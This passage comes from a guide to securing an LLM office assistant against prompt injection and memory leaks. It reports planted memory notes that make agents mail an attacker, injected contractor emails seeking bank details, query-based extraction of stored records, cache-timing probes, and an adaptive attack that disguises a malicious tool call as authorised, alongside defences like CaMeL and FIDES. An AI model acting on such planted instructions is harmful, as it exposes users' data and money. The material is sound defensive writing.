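| A check on who wrote each message | 0% | None |
| A model that checks each message before the agent saves anything from it | 1.5% | 0.4% of messages |
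| A model that checks each memory after recall | 3.0% | 2.2% of memories |

All four together added 4.5%. None of them caused a detectable loss of accuracy, though the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. The check after recall withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, and an audit of 50 withheld memories found a good reason to withhold only two. The check judged each memory as a short extract, without the conversation it came from or the question it was meant to answer. The check on who wrote each message appears to have no downside, but every message in the test counted as the user's own, so it had nothing to block.

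### Recording where each entry came from

Provenance is a record of where an entry came from. For Ruth's assistant, ordinary code would attach the sender and date of the roofer's email to any note the model wrote after reading it. The model can't do this reliably, because it may write "Ruth has approved the new account" without mentioning the email.

The record of where an entry came from has to carry over when the model rewrites that entry. If a summary draws on Ruth's words and the roofer's, the application should treat it as partly the roofer's. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a system that signs each entry and records which entries the model derived from which others. This added less than a millisecond per operation. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the entry since the application saved it, but the entry may still be false.

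Some systems instead estimate an entry's trustworthiness from its content. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that attackers can exploit this, because a confident-sounding statement gets a high score. It proposes using the lower of two scores, one for content and one for source. If the roofer's note scored 0.9 for its confident wording and 0.2 for its origin, the application would use 0.2.

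In tests reported in *Forget to Improve* (2026), a source check cut the success rate of planted entries from nearly 80% to zero when memory held two to fifteen of them. The check worked because every planted entry arrived through a route the system already distrusted. It was less effective when the attacker could forge an entry's source.

Ranking entries by provenance can also fail badly. *Utility Under Attack* describes a setting where, across 120 questions, trusted entries pushed out every untrusted one, including all the evidence the agent needed, and accuracy fell to about 4%. Calder & Finch could easily have the same problem, because a property manager's work depends on what contractors and tenants tell her. The paper suggests reserving some places for each kind of source instead of lowering the scores of untrusted entries, but nobody has built that version yet.

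### Letting entries expire

An expiry date limits how long a planted note can do harm. In *Forget to Improve*, selective forgetting cut the presence of planted entries to a fifth within three rounds, while genuine ones stayed. Expiry loses little useful information when the facts would go out of date anyway, as a contractor's holiday dates do.

An expiry date on stored memories gives no protection before the date arrives, and some attacks renew the planted memory. In *Zombie Agents*, the planted text sent the agent back to the attacker's page, where the agent picked up a new copy with a new date. Expiry therefore needs to be combined with a limit on what the assistant can save from outside pages.

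### Separating facts from instructions

A builder can give memory fixed fields, such as a preferred meeting time or a building's address, with no place for a rule like "copy all mail to this address". This prevents the kind of entry that caused the harm in Leong's follow-up tests. But as with typed plugin inputs, a false value such as the roofer's account number still fits the field.

Telling the model to treat memories only as information is a much weaker defense. Leong labeled each recalled entry as not validated, but both models tested still sent mail to the attacker in 50 of 50 runs. A direct order to ignore any mail rules found in memory worked every time with GPT-5.1 and never with GPT-4.1 mini. Yang and colleagues tried repeating the task, marking outside text, and warning the model about that text, but attacks still succeeded more than 60% of the time with each defense.

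### Limiting what an entry can cause

The application can let the model read an untrusted entry but block risky actions that depend on it. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a gate that does this. The gate preserves the record of an entry's source when the entry is written to memory, then checks that record just before the agent acts. Because the application keeps the record outside the model's text, a summary that makes the entry sound safe can't change the gate's decision.

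Leong tried the cruder method of removing the function that recalls memories. This stopped the attack on eight of nine models that ran locally, but other models still followed the rule. When Mistral Large 3 couldn't recall it, the model searched the document collection, found the original memo and obeyed that in 39 of 40 runs. GPT-5.1 did the same in 74 of 99. When Leong removed the document search too, the attack succeeded in none of 905 runs. Deleting a planted note is therefore not enough if the document it came from is still on the drive.

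A narrower filter left recall in place but removed any email address that the user hadn't typed in the current message. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to zero on the three models with reliable results. An attacker who knew about the filter could disguise the address, so it is safer to check the recipient the same way when the mail plugin is about to send.

### Rules for Ruth's memory

The IT manager can combine these fixes according to how much harm each kind of note could do. The expiry periods here are only a starting point.

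| Kind of note | How the assistant saves it | Expiry | What it may affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's own preferences | She presses a button | One year | Suggestions and drafts |
| Facts from the firm's files | With a link to the file | 90 days | Answers, after checking the file again |
| Facts from outside mail or web pages | She presses a button that shows the sender | 30 days | Answers that name the sender |
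| Rules about sending, sharing or paying | Not at all; the IT manager sets them in code | None | Nothing |

To test the rules, he sends the assistant 20 emails, each with a different harmless false fact, such as a new day for the window cleaner. He counts how many facts it saves, how many it recalls in a new session, and how many change an answer or a calendar entry. He should read the stored notes directly instead of asking the assistant what it remembers. He should also ask it to complete a task as well as draft one, since a draft may not show what the assistant would do. Saved notes can also leak without any planted text, which needs a separate test.

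The assistant should not keep any payment details in memory. When Ruth asks where to send the roofer's money, it should direct her to the firm's supplier record, which only the accounts team can change.

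## How stored context leaks without a planted instruction

The last set of tests looked for false notes in Ruth's memory. True notes can also do harm if the application shows them to the wrong person, which can happen without anyone planting anything. Most of these leaks come from faults in design or ordinary code. The right check depends on which boundary the information crosses.

### One user's data shown to another

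On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of another user's conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces this to a bug in the server software, which did not involve the model.

ChatGPT's servers kept user information in a cache, a fast temporary store, to avoid querying the main database every time. They reached the cache through a pool of shared connections, each of which worked like two queues, one for requests and one for replies. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the queue and went to the next request on that connection. Usually this caused an error, but sometimes the leftover data was of the expected type, and the server accepted another person's data as valid. The bug became visible when OpenAI made a server change that caused a spike in cancellations.

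The fault may also have exposed payment details, including names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI estimates that the number whose details reached someone else was extremely low, because the other person had to open a particular email or account page. The company fixed the bug and added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. The check is more useful to other developers than the bug fix, because it would also catch a mix-up with a different cause.

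Agents can make the same mistake with memory. If an application keeps everybody's notes in one store and searches them by meaning, one user's question can bring back a colleague's note. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study, MemLeak, that found this leak in tests with synthetic users. Any one of three measures blocked it: a separate store for each user, a filter on the owner's name, or an ownership check on the text that the search returned. Most of the survey's authors work for MemTensor, a memory-software company. A builder should probably combine separate stores with the ownership check, since the ChatGPT fault shows that a request can return somebody else's record. Neither measure stops a hostile plugin. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes an attack that used one to extract memories despite isolation between users.

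To test this, the IT manager can reuse the invented words from his test of the shared drive, giving a different word to each of two accounts and asking each account about the other's. He should repeat the test with both accounts sending many requests at once and cancelling some of them halfway, because sending one request at a time would never have exposed the ChatGPT bug.

### Records drawn out by questions

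*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested whether someone who could only type queries could get an agent to reveal what other people had asked it. The paper tested two agents: EHRAgent, which writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, and RAP, which shops on a simulated website. Like the agents in the MINJA tests, both retrieve past queries similar to the current one and use them as examples. Both ran on GPT-4o, and each had 200 records in its memory.

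A plain request to repeat everything in the context window failed because the window also held long descriptions of the task and the available functions. The attacking queries therefore asked the agent to give the earlier queries before doing any other work, and in a form it could produce. The shopping agent can only search and click, so the attacker had it type the earlier queries into the shop's search box.

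| Result of 30 attacking queries | EHRAgent | RAP |
|---|---|---|
| Different records retrieved | 55 | 27 |
| Different records extracted | 50 | 26 |
| Extracted when the query didn't specify the form | 36 | 6 |

The first two rows are nearly equal because the agents leaked almost everything they retrieved. The attacker's queries kept retrieving the same records, which limited how many he could extract. More varied queries would help him, and the number extracted was still rising when the researchers stopped at 50 queries.

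The application's search method also affects how much leaks. EHRAgent compares queries by edit distance, roughly the number of characters that must change to turn one query into the other. When the researchers switched it to comparing meaning, the number extracted fell from 50 to 20. They also conclude that a larger memory is riskier. The total extracted did rise, from 31 records to 59, as the memory grew from 50 to 500, but the share extracted fell from 62% to 12%. Llama 3 70B leaked less than GPT-4o on the shopping task, but it also completed only 8% of its ordinary shopping tasks, against about 40% for GPT-4o, so its lower leakage is weak evidence of caution.

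All users in these tests shared one memory. If each user had a separate store, Ruth could extract only her own queries, making the attack mostly pointless. The results apply to applications that deliberately share memory between users, such as a support agent that learns from earlier customers' cases. These applications should remove names and other personal details before saving an example.

An attacker who can't extract records may still be able to confirm that one exists. Lin and colleagues describe a test, MRM-MIA, that uses repeated questions to work out whether a known record is in an agent's memory. At a letting firm, the existence of a note about a tenant and an eviction could itself be sensitive.

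A tester can check whether an agent's memory is pooled across accounts by saving ten invented queries from one account and asking for them from another. The test requests the queries in every form the agent can produce, since they can leak through a search box, a saved file or a calendar entry as well as a reply.

### True facts in the wrong message

Ruth tells her assistant that she has hospital treatment on Tuesdays so that it won't book meetings then. When a contractor suggests a Tuesday, the assistant drafts a reply explaining that she will be at the hospital. The information is true and came from Ruth, and no permission check would block its use because the assistant was allowed to read it.

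Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which covers such cases, privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that fits the norms of the setting. The same fact can be proper in a message to a doctor and improper in one to a landlord. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark based on this theory.

They invented ten people with an average of 147 facts each, and about 46 tasks per person, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. To decide which facts belonged in which message, they had GPT-5 answer as three people with different attitudes to privacy, and scored only the facts on which all the answers agreed. Of the scored facts, an average of about 7 were needed for a task and about 84 did not belong in the message. The model under test received the person's memories along with the task and wrote each message five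 times. Another model then listed the facts that each message stated in full.

Two scores come out of this:

- *Completeness* is the share of needed facts that the message includes, averaged over tasks.
- *Violation* is the share of facts that the model reveals at least once where they don't belong, in any task and any of the five drafts.

Violation is a worst-case score and grows with use. If a fact has a 5% chance of slipping into any one draft, its chance of appearing in at least one of five is

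*1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.23*

GPT-5's violation score of 25.1% is therefore not the share of its messages that leaked something. With one draft per task, it had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. Ruth doesn't usually ask for five drafts of an email, so 9.6% is closer to what she might see if her notes were as rich as these.

| Model | Violation (lower is better) | Completeness (higher is better) |
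|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

Mireshghallah and colleagues see a trade-off between leaking information and leaving out what the task needs. The trade-off is fairly weak across models but clearer within a single model. GPT-5 did better than o3 on both scores, and Mistral did badly on both. When the researchers gave GPT-5 stricter privacy instructions, violations fell but so did completeness, because the model wrote less overall instead of choosing better what to include. It tended to find the right subject but misjudge which details to share. When writing to a financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed and leaked 14.3% of those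 it didn't.

These numbers call for caution because the test used invented people and models from 2025 or earlier, none of which had plugins. GPT-5 both supplied the labels and took the test, which may have made its results look better. The judge counted a fact only if the message gave its full value, so conveying only the gist neither helped nor hurt a model's score.

Training may work better than instructions. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports a training method that kept a small Qwen model's violations below 5% over 48 tasks, compared with about 26% without it. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that harmless-looking fine-tuning can make a model worse at selecting which memories belong in a message, so a firm that fine-tunes its assistant should repeat the test afterwards.

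The easiest fix is to store less. "Not available on Tuesdays" is enough for Ruth's purpose, and the model can't leak a reason that was never stored. The application's code can also leave personal notes out of the context window when the task is a message to an outsider. The IT manager tests the result by giving a test account some private facts, asking for 40 routine messages, and counting the private facts that appear. The manager also counts the needed facts that are missing, because an assistant that left everything out would pass on the first count alone.

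### Reply times that reveal an earlier prompt

Companies that run models cache prompts so that when a request begins with the same text as a recent one, the server can reuse the calculations it made for that text. This cuts the wait before the reply starts by up to 80%, according to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*. If unrelated customers share the cache, one can learn from a fast reply that another recently sent the same text.

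Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, built a test for this.

1. From one account, send a prompt of 5,000 random letters, up to 25 times, so that it enters the cache.
2. From another account, send a prompt that matches the first 95% of it, and time the first text token of the reply.
3. Send a completely new random prompt of the same length and time that too.
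4. Collect 250 times of each kind and compare them.

Without a shared cache, the two sets of times should look alike. The researchers reported caching only when a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

The researchers tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 and detected caching at eight. Seven of these shared a cache among all their customers, including OpenAI, though only for an embedding model. OpenAI's chat model shared a cache only within each customer's organisation, as its documentation said. After the researchers reported their results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed the embedding model. Failing to detect caching is weaker evidence than detecting it, because the test found no difference in DeepSeek's reply times even though DeepSeek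 openly caches prompts.

An attacker learns little from this, because he must already have the text and finds out only that someone sent it recently. Gu and colleagues couldn't recover an unknown prompt piece by piece, because one wrong guess ends the match and every guess enters the cache, which spoils repeat measurements. They think a standard form with a few blanks might be easier to recover. For Ruth's assistant, an outsider would also have to reproduce the IT manager's instructions exactly, since they come first in every request.

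Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user, which removes the leak. The large vendors separate customers more coarsely, according to OpenAI's *API prompt caching*, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and Microsoft's *Prompt caching*. The table gives the vendors' own claims.

| Vendor | Who shares a cache | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One organisation | At most an hour after last use; 24 hours with extended caching |
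| Anthropic | One workspace within an organisation; the whole organisation on Bedrock and Google Cloud | At least five minutes or an hour, then deleted "promptly, though not immediately" |
| Microsoft | One Azure subscription | At most an hour after last use; longer with extended retention |

A buyer can easily misread the middle column. If Calder & Finch rents its assistant from a supplier that sends every client's requests through one OpenAI account, the supplier is the organisation, and its clients may all share a cache. The firm should ask whether each client has a separate account or workspace. The supplier can check for sharing without timing responses, because OpenAI and Anthropic report how many text tokens of each request came from the cache. If the supplier sends a long random text for one client and then sends it again for another, none of that text should count as cached in the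 second request.

### Instructions the user was not meant to see

Suppose the IT manager's instructions tell the assistant not to discuss the sale of Mill Street. The context window in every employee's chat now shows that Mill Street is for sale. The model has to read an instruction to follow it, and it can repeat, translate or hint at anything it reads. OWASP therefore advises builders never to treat hidden context as secret.

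Two of the studies above incidentally support this. Mireshghallah and colleagues formatted their invented memories with the template that OpenAI used in September 2025, which they had obtained with a known technique for extracting system prompts. EHRAgent sometimes gave the attacker example queries from its system prompt instead of another user's records.

A filter on replies can catch a password, but it can't catch every way of implying that a building is for sale. It is safer to move each kind of sensitive text somewhere else.

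- Credentials belong in the plugin's code, which can attach the access token after the model has written the call.
- Limits, such as a £500 ceiling on the invoices the assistant may approve, belong in the plugin's code too.
- Confidential facts belong in files with correct permissions. If Ruth can't retrieve the directors' paper on Mill Street, the assistant needs no instruction to keep quiet about it.
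- Function descriptions should give a function's purpose and inputs. They don't need internal server names or comments from the developers.

The IT manager could test this by trying to get the assistant to reveal its instructions, but failing would show only that his own attempts didn't work. A quicker check is to print everything the application sends before Ruth's question and read it as if she and a competitor each had a copy. He then needs to remove anything he would mind either of them seeing.

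### What remains after deletion

An IT manager repairing a plugin pastes an API key into the chat and asks the assistant to remember how the connection works. The key is now in the chat log and possibly in a saved note. If the agent keeps its notes in ordinary files, as Claude Code does, other programs on the computer may be able to read the key, and backups will copy it. Code that checks each note for anything that looks like a credential before saving it would prevent most of this. Once a key has been saved, the service that issued it has to cancel it, because deleting the chat isn't enough.

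Personal details are harder to deal with because nobody can cancel them. Lin and colleagues list where one remembered item can leave copies: the original log, summaries, vector indexes, lessons the agent drew from it, shared stores and audit records. A "delete" button may remove only the entry the user can see.

An application can delete the copies if it records which sources went into each one. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, which keeps this record and uses encryption to make everything derived from a deleted source unreadable. Their tests on ten long conversations show that deleting this thoroughly has drawbacks.

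| How the application wrote its memories | Derived memories lost after deleting 1% of the conversation | Score on questions about the conversation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| From whole sessions | 73.0% | 27.8 to 13.8 |
| From four turns at a time | 3.8% | 31.8 to 30.7 |

LinEra treats everything the model could see while writing a memory as a source of that memory, so deleting one remark also deletes the whole session's summary. If a tenant asks the firm to erase what he told Ruth about his illness, and the only summary of that conversation also holds the boiler date, the firm has to delete both or keep both. Short summaries avoid most of this problem, and in these tests they also gave better answers before any deletions.

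Restoring a backup can undo deletions. If a firm restores last month's backup of an application's memory after a fault, it also restores whatever it has erased since, unless it keeps a list of erasures and applies them again.

To see what remains after deletion, the IT manager tells the assistant a fact about an invented tenant, waits until the application has summarised and indexed it, and deletes the chat. He then asks about the tenant in a new session, and again from an account that never saw the fact, so that he doesn't mistake a guess for a memory. A blank answer doesn't prove deletion, because the application's search may have missed text that is still stored. So he also searches the notes, summaries, logs and latest backup directly, and looks up the passages stored beside the vectors. He repeats the search after the longest retention period the supplier quotes. Until every copy has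 gone, the firm can't truthfully tell a real tenant that it has erased his details.

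## Choosing a design that limits what a deceived model can do

Each check so far closes one weakness in Ruth's assistant. The IT manager also has to decide how the parts should fit together, knowing that a stranger's text will sometimes steer the model. He can look for a model that is harder to deceive, or arrange the software so that a deceived model can't do much harm. Most builders will do some of both, but restricting the software usually makes the assistant less useful, so it matters how far he can rely on the model to resist deception.

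### A harder model or a safer system

A better-trained model protects every task, including unplanned ones, without removing any functions. That matters most for an agent such as the one in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, which can click and type wherever its user can. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that searches for exploits so that OpenAI can patch them before criminals use them. According to The Decoder, this search found a new class of attacks, and OpenAI responded with a newly trained model.

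In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), published in March, the company says that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because training makes the model refuse. It can't count the ones it doesn't know of. For Anthropic, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite results for Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, against attacks that adapted to it. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every try had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred tries would almost always succeed:

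*1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99*

The model therefore resisted some attacks much better than it did on average. But a stranger can easily send a hundred emails, so 63% is the relevant figure for attacks by email.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and OWASP recommend building protection into the system around the model. The NCSC's David C wants designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards, ordinary code that limits what the system can do, because a rule in code gives the same answer every time. OWASP's 2026 list, which Invicti quotes, advises builders to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Narisetty and colleagues write that SQL injection ended through a change in how software handles outside text, after attempts to recognise malicious text had failed.

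OpenAI takes nearly the same position in its March statement, comparing an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so it trains the worker and also caps refunds in software. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack, written as an ordinary follow-up about restructuring materials, that worked half the time in testing. It says filters usually miss attacks this well developed because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the context. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, also says that choices about memory, plugin permissions and delegation can contain or amplify these weaknesses.

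The sources agree that some attacks on today's systems will succeed and that the design has to limit the damage. They agree less about future models. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person, though it says this won't always be feasible or affordable. *AgentSys* (2026) suggests the opposite, because agents depend on following instructions in context, and models that get better at this also become more susceptible to injection. Both could be right about different attacks. A smarter model may ignore a crude command on a web page but still carry out a false compliance rule that looks like part of its job. The IT manager can pick the most resistant model he can afford, but he should design the rest of the system as if the model will fail.

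### Keep two of the three

The simplest design rule is to avoid giving an assistant private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out all at once, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". If an assistant has all three, somebody who can write the untrusted text may be able to steal the data. Taking away any one of them stops that theft.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" (2025) turns this into a limit for each session. An agent may do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside. If a task needs all three, a person must supervise it. The third property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers an assistant that can't send anything out but could delete Ruth's calendar.

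Calder & Finch could apply the rule with three kinds of session. The first reads outside mail and private files but can only answer Ruth. The second uses the firm's own records and can send mail, but never opens anything an outsider wrote. The third browses contractors' websites and fills in booking forms, with no access to private data. A session with two of the properties is safer than one with all three, but it isn't always safe. In the third session, a steered assistant could still book the wrong contractor at the firm's expense.

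It is easy to undercount how many of the three properties a session has. The shared drive holds both private files and contractors' brochures, so searching it gives a session two of the three. Memory can carry outside text into a session that appears to contain none. The firm also has to find every outward channel, including image addresses and file scanners, before it can say that a session has none.

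David C relays a stricter version from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Once the assistant opens the roofer's email, it may do only what the roofer could do, which at Calder & Finch is almost nothing. This is a good default and easy to explain to staff, but applied literally it also blocks the boiler request, because the assistant has to write to Ruth's calendar after reading a contractor's message.

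### Asking a person first

If a person must approve the risky step, the assistant can keep all three properties. According to Fortune (2025), Atlas has a "Watch mode" in which the user must explicitly confirm actions such as sending messages or making payments. Atlas also has a logged-out mode, which follows the Rule of Two instead because it works without the user's passwords.

There is little evidence that people review such requests reliably. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, warn that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, warn of confirmation fatigue and of attackers who deceive the reviewer directly. Both warnings are plausible, but neither comes with a measured rate, so a firm that relies on approval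 doesn't know how often it fails.

People might miss many of the malicious requests they are asked to confirm, as a hypothetical example shows. If Ruth is asked to confirm 40 requests a day and one in 4,000 is malicious, she'll see her first malicious request after about 100 working days. By then she will have correctly clicked "Allow" thousands of times.

Builders can make user approval more reliable by asking for it less often and showing more information when they do. OpenAI's Safe Url, already part of ChatGPT, tries to detect when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. It then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that tracing an action back to the data behind it could also make approval more reliable. Ruth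 would have a fair chance of judging a request that showed the account number, the recipient's address and the fact that the address came from a roofer's email, rather than just "Send email?"

Users can also reduce the need for approval by narrowing what they ask an agent to do. OpenAI advises giving the agent a specific task instead of telling it to take whatever action is needed, because wide latitude makes it easier for hidden text to influence the agent.

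### Patterns that restrict the work in advance

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current models, so they ask which narrower agents are safe to build. Their starting principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six patterns for achieving this.

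In the **action-selector** pattern, the model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions. For example, a tenant who asks how to change a password gets the link to the settings page. The model never sees the results of the action, so text in a fetched document can't steer it, but the assistant also can't summarise or answer questions about anything it fetches.

With **plan-then-execute**, the model lists its plugin calls before it reads any outside text. If Ruth asks the assistant to send today's appointments to her director, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the director. The roofer's invitation can't add a call or change the recipient, but it can alter the body of the email. Builders should check which inputs the plan leaves open. If the plan includes a web search and the model writes the query after reading mail, injected text could put a bank account number into the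 query.

**Map-reduce** suits tasks that involve many documents. For example, to find this month's invoices, the application gives each file to a separate model that has no plugins and may return only yes or no. A second stage collects the files marked yes and sends them to the accounts team. A malicious file can cause the model to mark it as an invoice, but its author could get the same result by sending an invoice.

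The **dual LLM** pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, extends this isolation to more complicated work. A privileged model plans and calls plugins but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that can't call plugins. When the quarantined model finds an address in an email, ordinary code stores it under a label such as VAR1. The privileged model can then call a plugin to send a message to VAR1 without reading what VAR1 contains, so instructions hidden there never reach it.

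**Code-then-execute** goes further, and the privileged model writes a short program for the whole task.

The sixth pattern, **context minimisation**, addresses manipulative text in the user's own prompt. In the paper's example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to win a large discount. The application turns the request into a database search, then removes the customer's words before the model writes its reply.

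Beurer-Kellner and colleagues match the patterns to ten kinds of application. For a mail and calendar assistant like Ruth's, they suggest plan-then-execute, dual LLM or code-then-execute. A customer-service chatbot can use the action-selector, perhaps with context minimisation. For a software engineering agent they list only dual LLM.

### One request under CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is a working version of code-then-execute. It adds a record of where each value came from and who may receive it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL treats the model as a black box, so builders can use it with models whose internals they can't access.

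The permission review took away the assistant's ability to send mail. A CaMeL-style design might let the firm give it back. Suppose Ruth types: "Find the date of the Mill Street boiler inspection in my mail and send it to the caretaker." The privileged model sees only her words and the function descriptions, and writes this plan:

```
messages = search_mail("Mill Street boiler inspection")
date     = quarantined_model("inspection date", messages)
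address  = staff_directory("Mill Street caretaker")
send_mail(address, date)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan line by line and labels each value. The labels here follow rules that Calder & Finch might set.

| Value | Where it came from | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| messages | Outside mail | Staff |
| date | Outside mail, through the quarantined model | Staff |
| address | The firm's directory | Staff |

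1. The search returns the contractor's message and also one from the roofer, who has mentioned the boiler so that his email will match. His text tells the assistant to forward the landlords' bank details.
2. The quarantined model reads both messages. Even if it obeys the roofer, it has no plugin to call, and the interpreter accepts only a date from it.
3. The directory supplies the caretaker's address.
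4. Before sending, the interpreter checks the labels. The firm's rule says that a recipient must come from Ruth's own words or the directory, and that the recipient must be allowed to receive the contents. Both conditions hold, so the email goes out.

The roofer's attempt fails because the plan has no step that fetches bank details, and nothing he writes can add one. If Ruth had asked the assistant to reply to "the address in the contractor's email", the system would have labelled the address as coming from outside mail. The check would then have held the message for Ruth's approval.

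But the roofer can still give a false date. Since it is a valid date and is allowed to go to staff, the caretaker will wait for the inspector on the wrong day.

### How FIDES differs

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES for agents that choose each step after seeing the last result. It labels data for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and for confidentiality, which can be a list of permitted readers. When the assistant combines two sources, the result is untrusted if either source was, and only people allowed to read both may receive it. For a note that draws on an inspection message and a landlord's payment record, the calculation might be

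*{Ruth, caretaker, accounts} ∩ {Ruth, accounts} = {Ruth, accounts}*

so the assistant can't send the note to the caretaker.

The context window has a label too. If the roofer's email enters the window, the whole window is labelled untrusted, and FIDES blocks risky calls from then on. To avoid this, FIDES puts the email in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. When the planner needs a fact from the email, a quarantined model extracts it in a fixed form, such as a date or a yes-or-no answer. For this reason, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes both CaMeL and FIDES as versions of the dual LLM pattern.

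Costa and colleagues also explain which tasks are harder when the planner can't see the data. They call a task *data independent* if one sequence of calls solves it whatever the data is. Sending the caretaker a date is data independent, but "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do list" isn't, because the planner can't choose its calls until it knows what the list contains. A design that hides the list from the planner must either fail at this task or reveal some of the contents in a restricted form.

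### What the protection costs, and how well it holds

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for the same agent without protection. No attack within CaMeL's stated scope succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the unprotected agent.

FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark when it had suitable rules. Attacks got through when the rules were switched off, so hiding text in variables isn't enough to stop them. With the rules enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when using GPT-4o, and 16% more when using o1, a model that reasons before answering. With the rules off, its added components reduced task completion by 6.3%.

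The tests of both systems used fixed attacks, and Narisetty and colleagues point out that model-level defences also looked strong until attackers adapted. They ran an adaptive test on Progent, a related system that checks the function name and inputs of each plugin call against a set of rules. A builder can put Progent in front of an existing agent, but would have to rewrite the agent to use CaMeL. Progent is vulnerable because a language model writes its rules and can loosen them during the task, so the adaptive attack presented the malicious call as a routine, already authorised step.

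| Result, averaged over three applications | No protection | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User's tasks completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the standard one, possibly because its gentler wording also persuaded the agent less. Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, and the agent completed far fewer of its user's tasks. The test used one small model and one handwritten attack. It has not been peer-reviewed, and the researchers' company builds tools of this kind. They acknowledge that a stronger attack, especially one that uses only permitted actions, might still succeed.

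*INFUSE* (October 2026) gives a reason not to rely on system design alone. It adapted CaMeL's central idea and Progent to agents that type commands into a computer's shell, and ran five models on 200 combinations of attack and task for each condition. Neither control clearly reduced the attack success rate, probably because one permitted shell command can do almost anything, so a check on commands can't easily separate harmful uses from legitimate ones. Meta-SecAlign, a trained defence that did badly against adaptive attackers elsewhere, did reduce the rate. *INFUSE* limits its conclusion to these adaptations, and Ruth's assistant, with its few narrow functions, is a much easier case. CaMeL's published results may not carry over to agents that run shell commands.

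Narisetty and colleagues also cite AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, on which Progent and CaMeL had trouble assigning the right rules and blocked legitimate work. This is consistent with the lower completion rates and suggests that builders will spend more time on the rules than on the software.

### Attacks that remain

False content is the largest gap. CaMeL's stated scope excludes attacks whose only result is text, such as a poisoned document that produces a misleading summary. If Ruth acts on the summary herself, the interpreter has no plugin call to check. The defences against this are less certain: a model that resists manipulation, answers that cite their sources, and a second source for anything important.

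A program's actions can also leak private information, even when nothing it sends contains that information. Suppose a plan visits a debt adviser's website only if a tenant's file shows arrears. The visit contains no private text, but the site's owner could infer from it that the tenant is in arrears. CaMeL's developers demonstrated this kind of indirect leak, and another in which the attacker triggers an error. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that the plans use a restricted form of Python, and that Python's error handling makes it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

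This protection also depends on correct labels. Text that a user pastes into a request counts as the user's own words, even if someone else wrote it. Narisetty and colleagues warn that FIDES treats data as trusted if a builder forgets to label it. A builder can at least change that default to untrusted.

Some tasks require outside text to determine what the model does. For example, a user might reasonably ask, "If this email is a meeting request, add it to my calendar." Current designs require the user to approve the action, which brings back the problem of tired reviewers. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the area, and nothing published in 2026 seems to have solved it.

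### A standard place to put the rules

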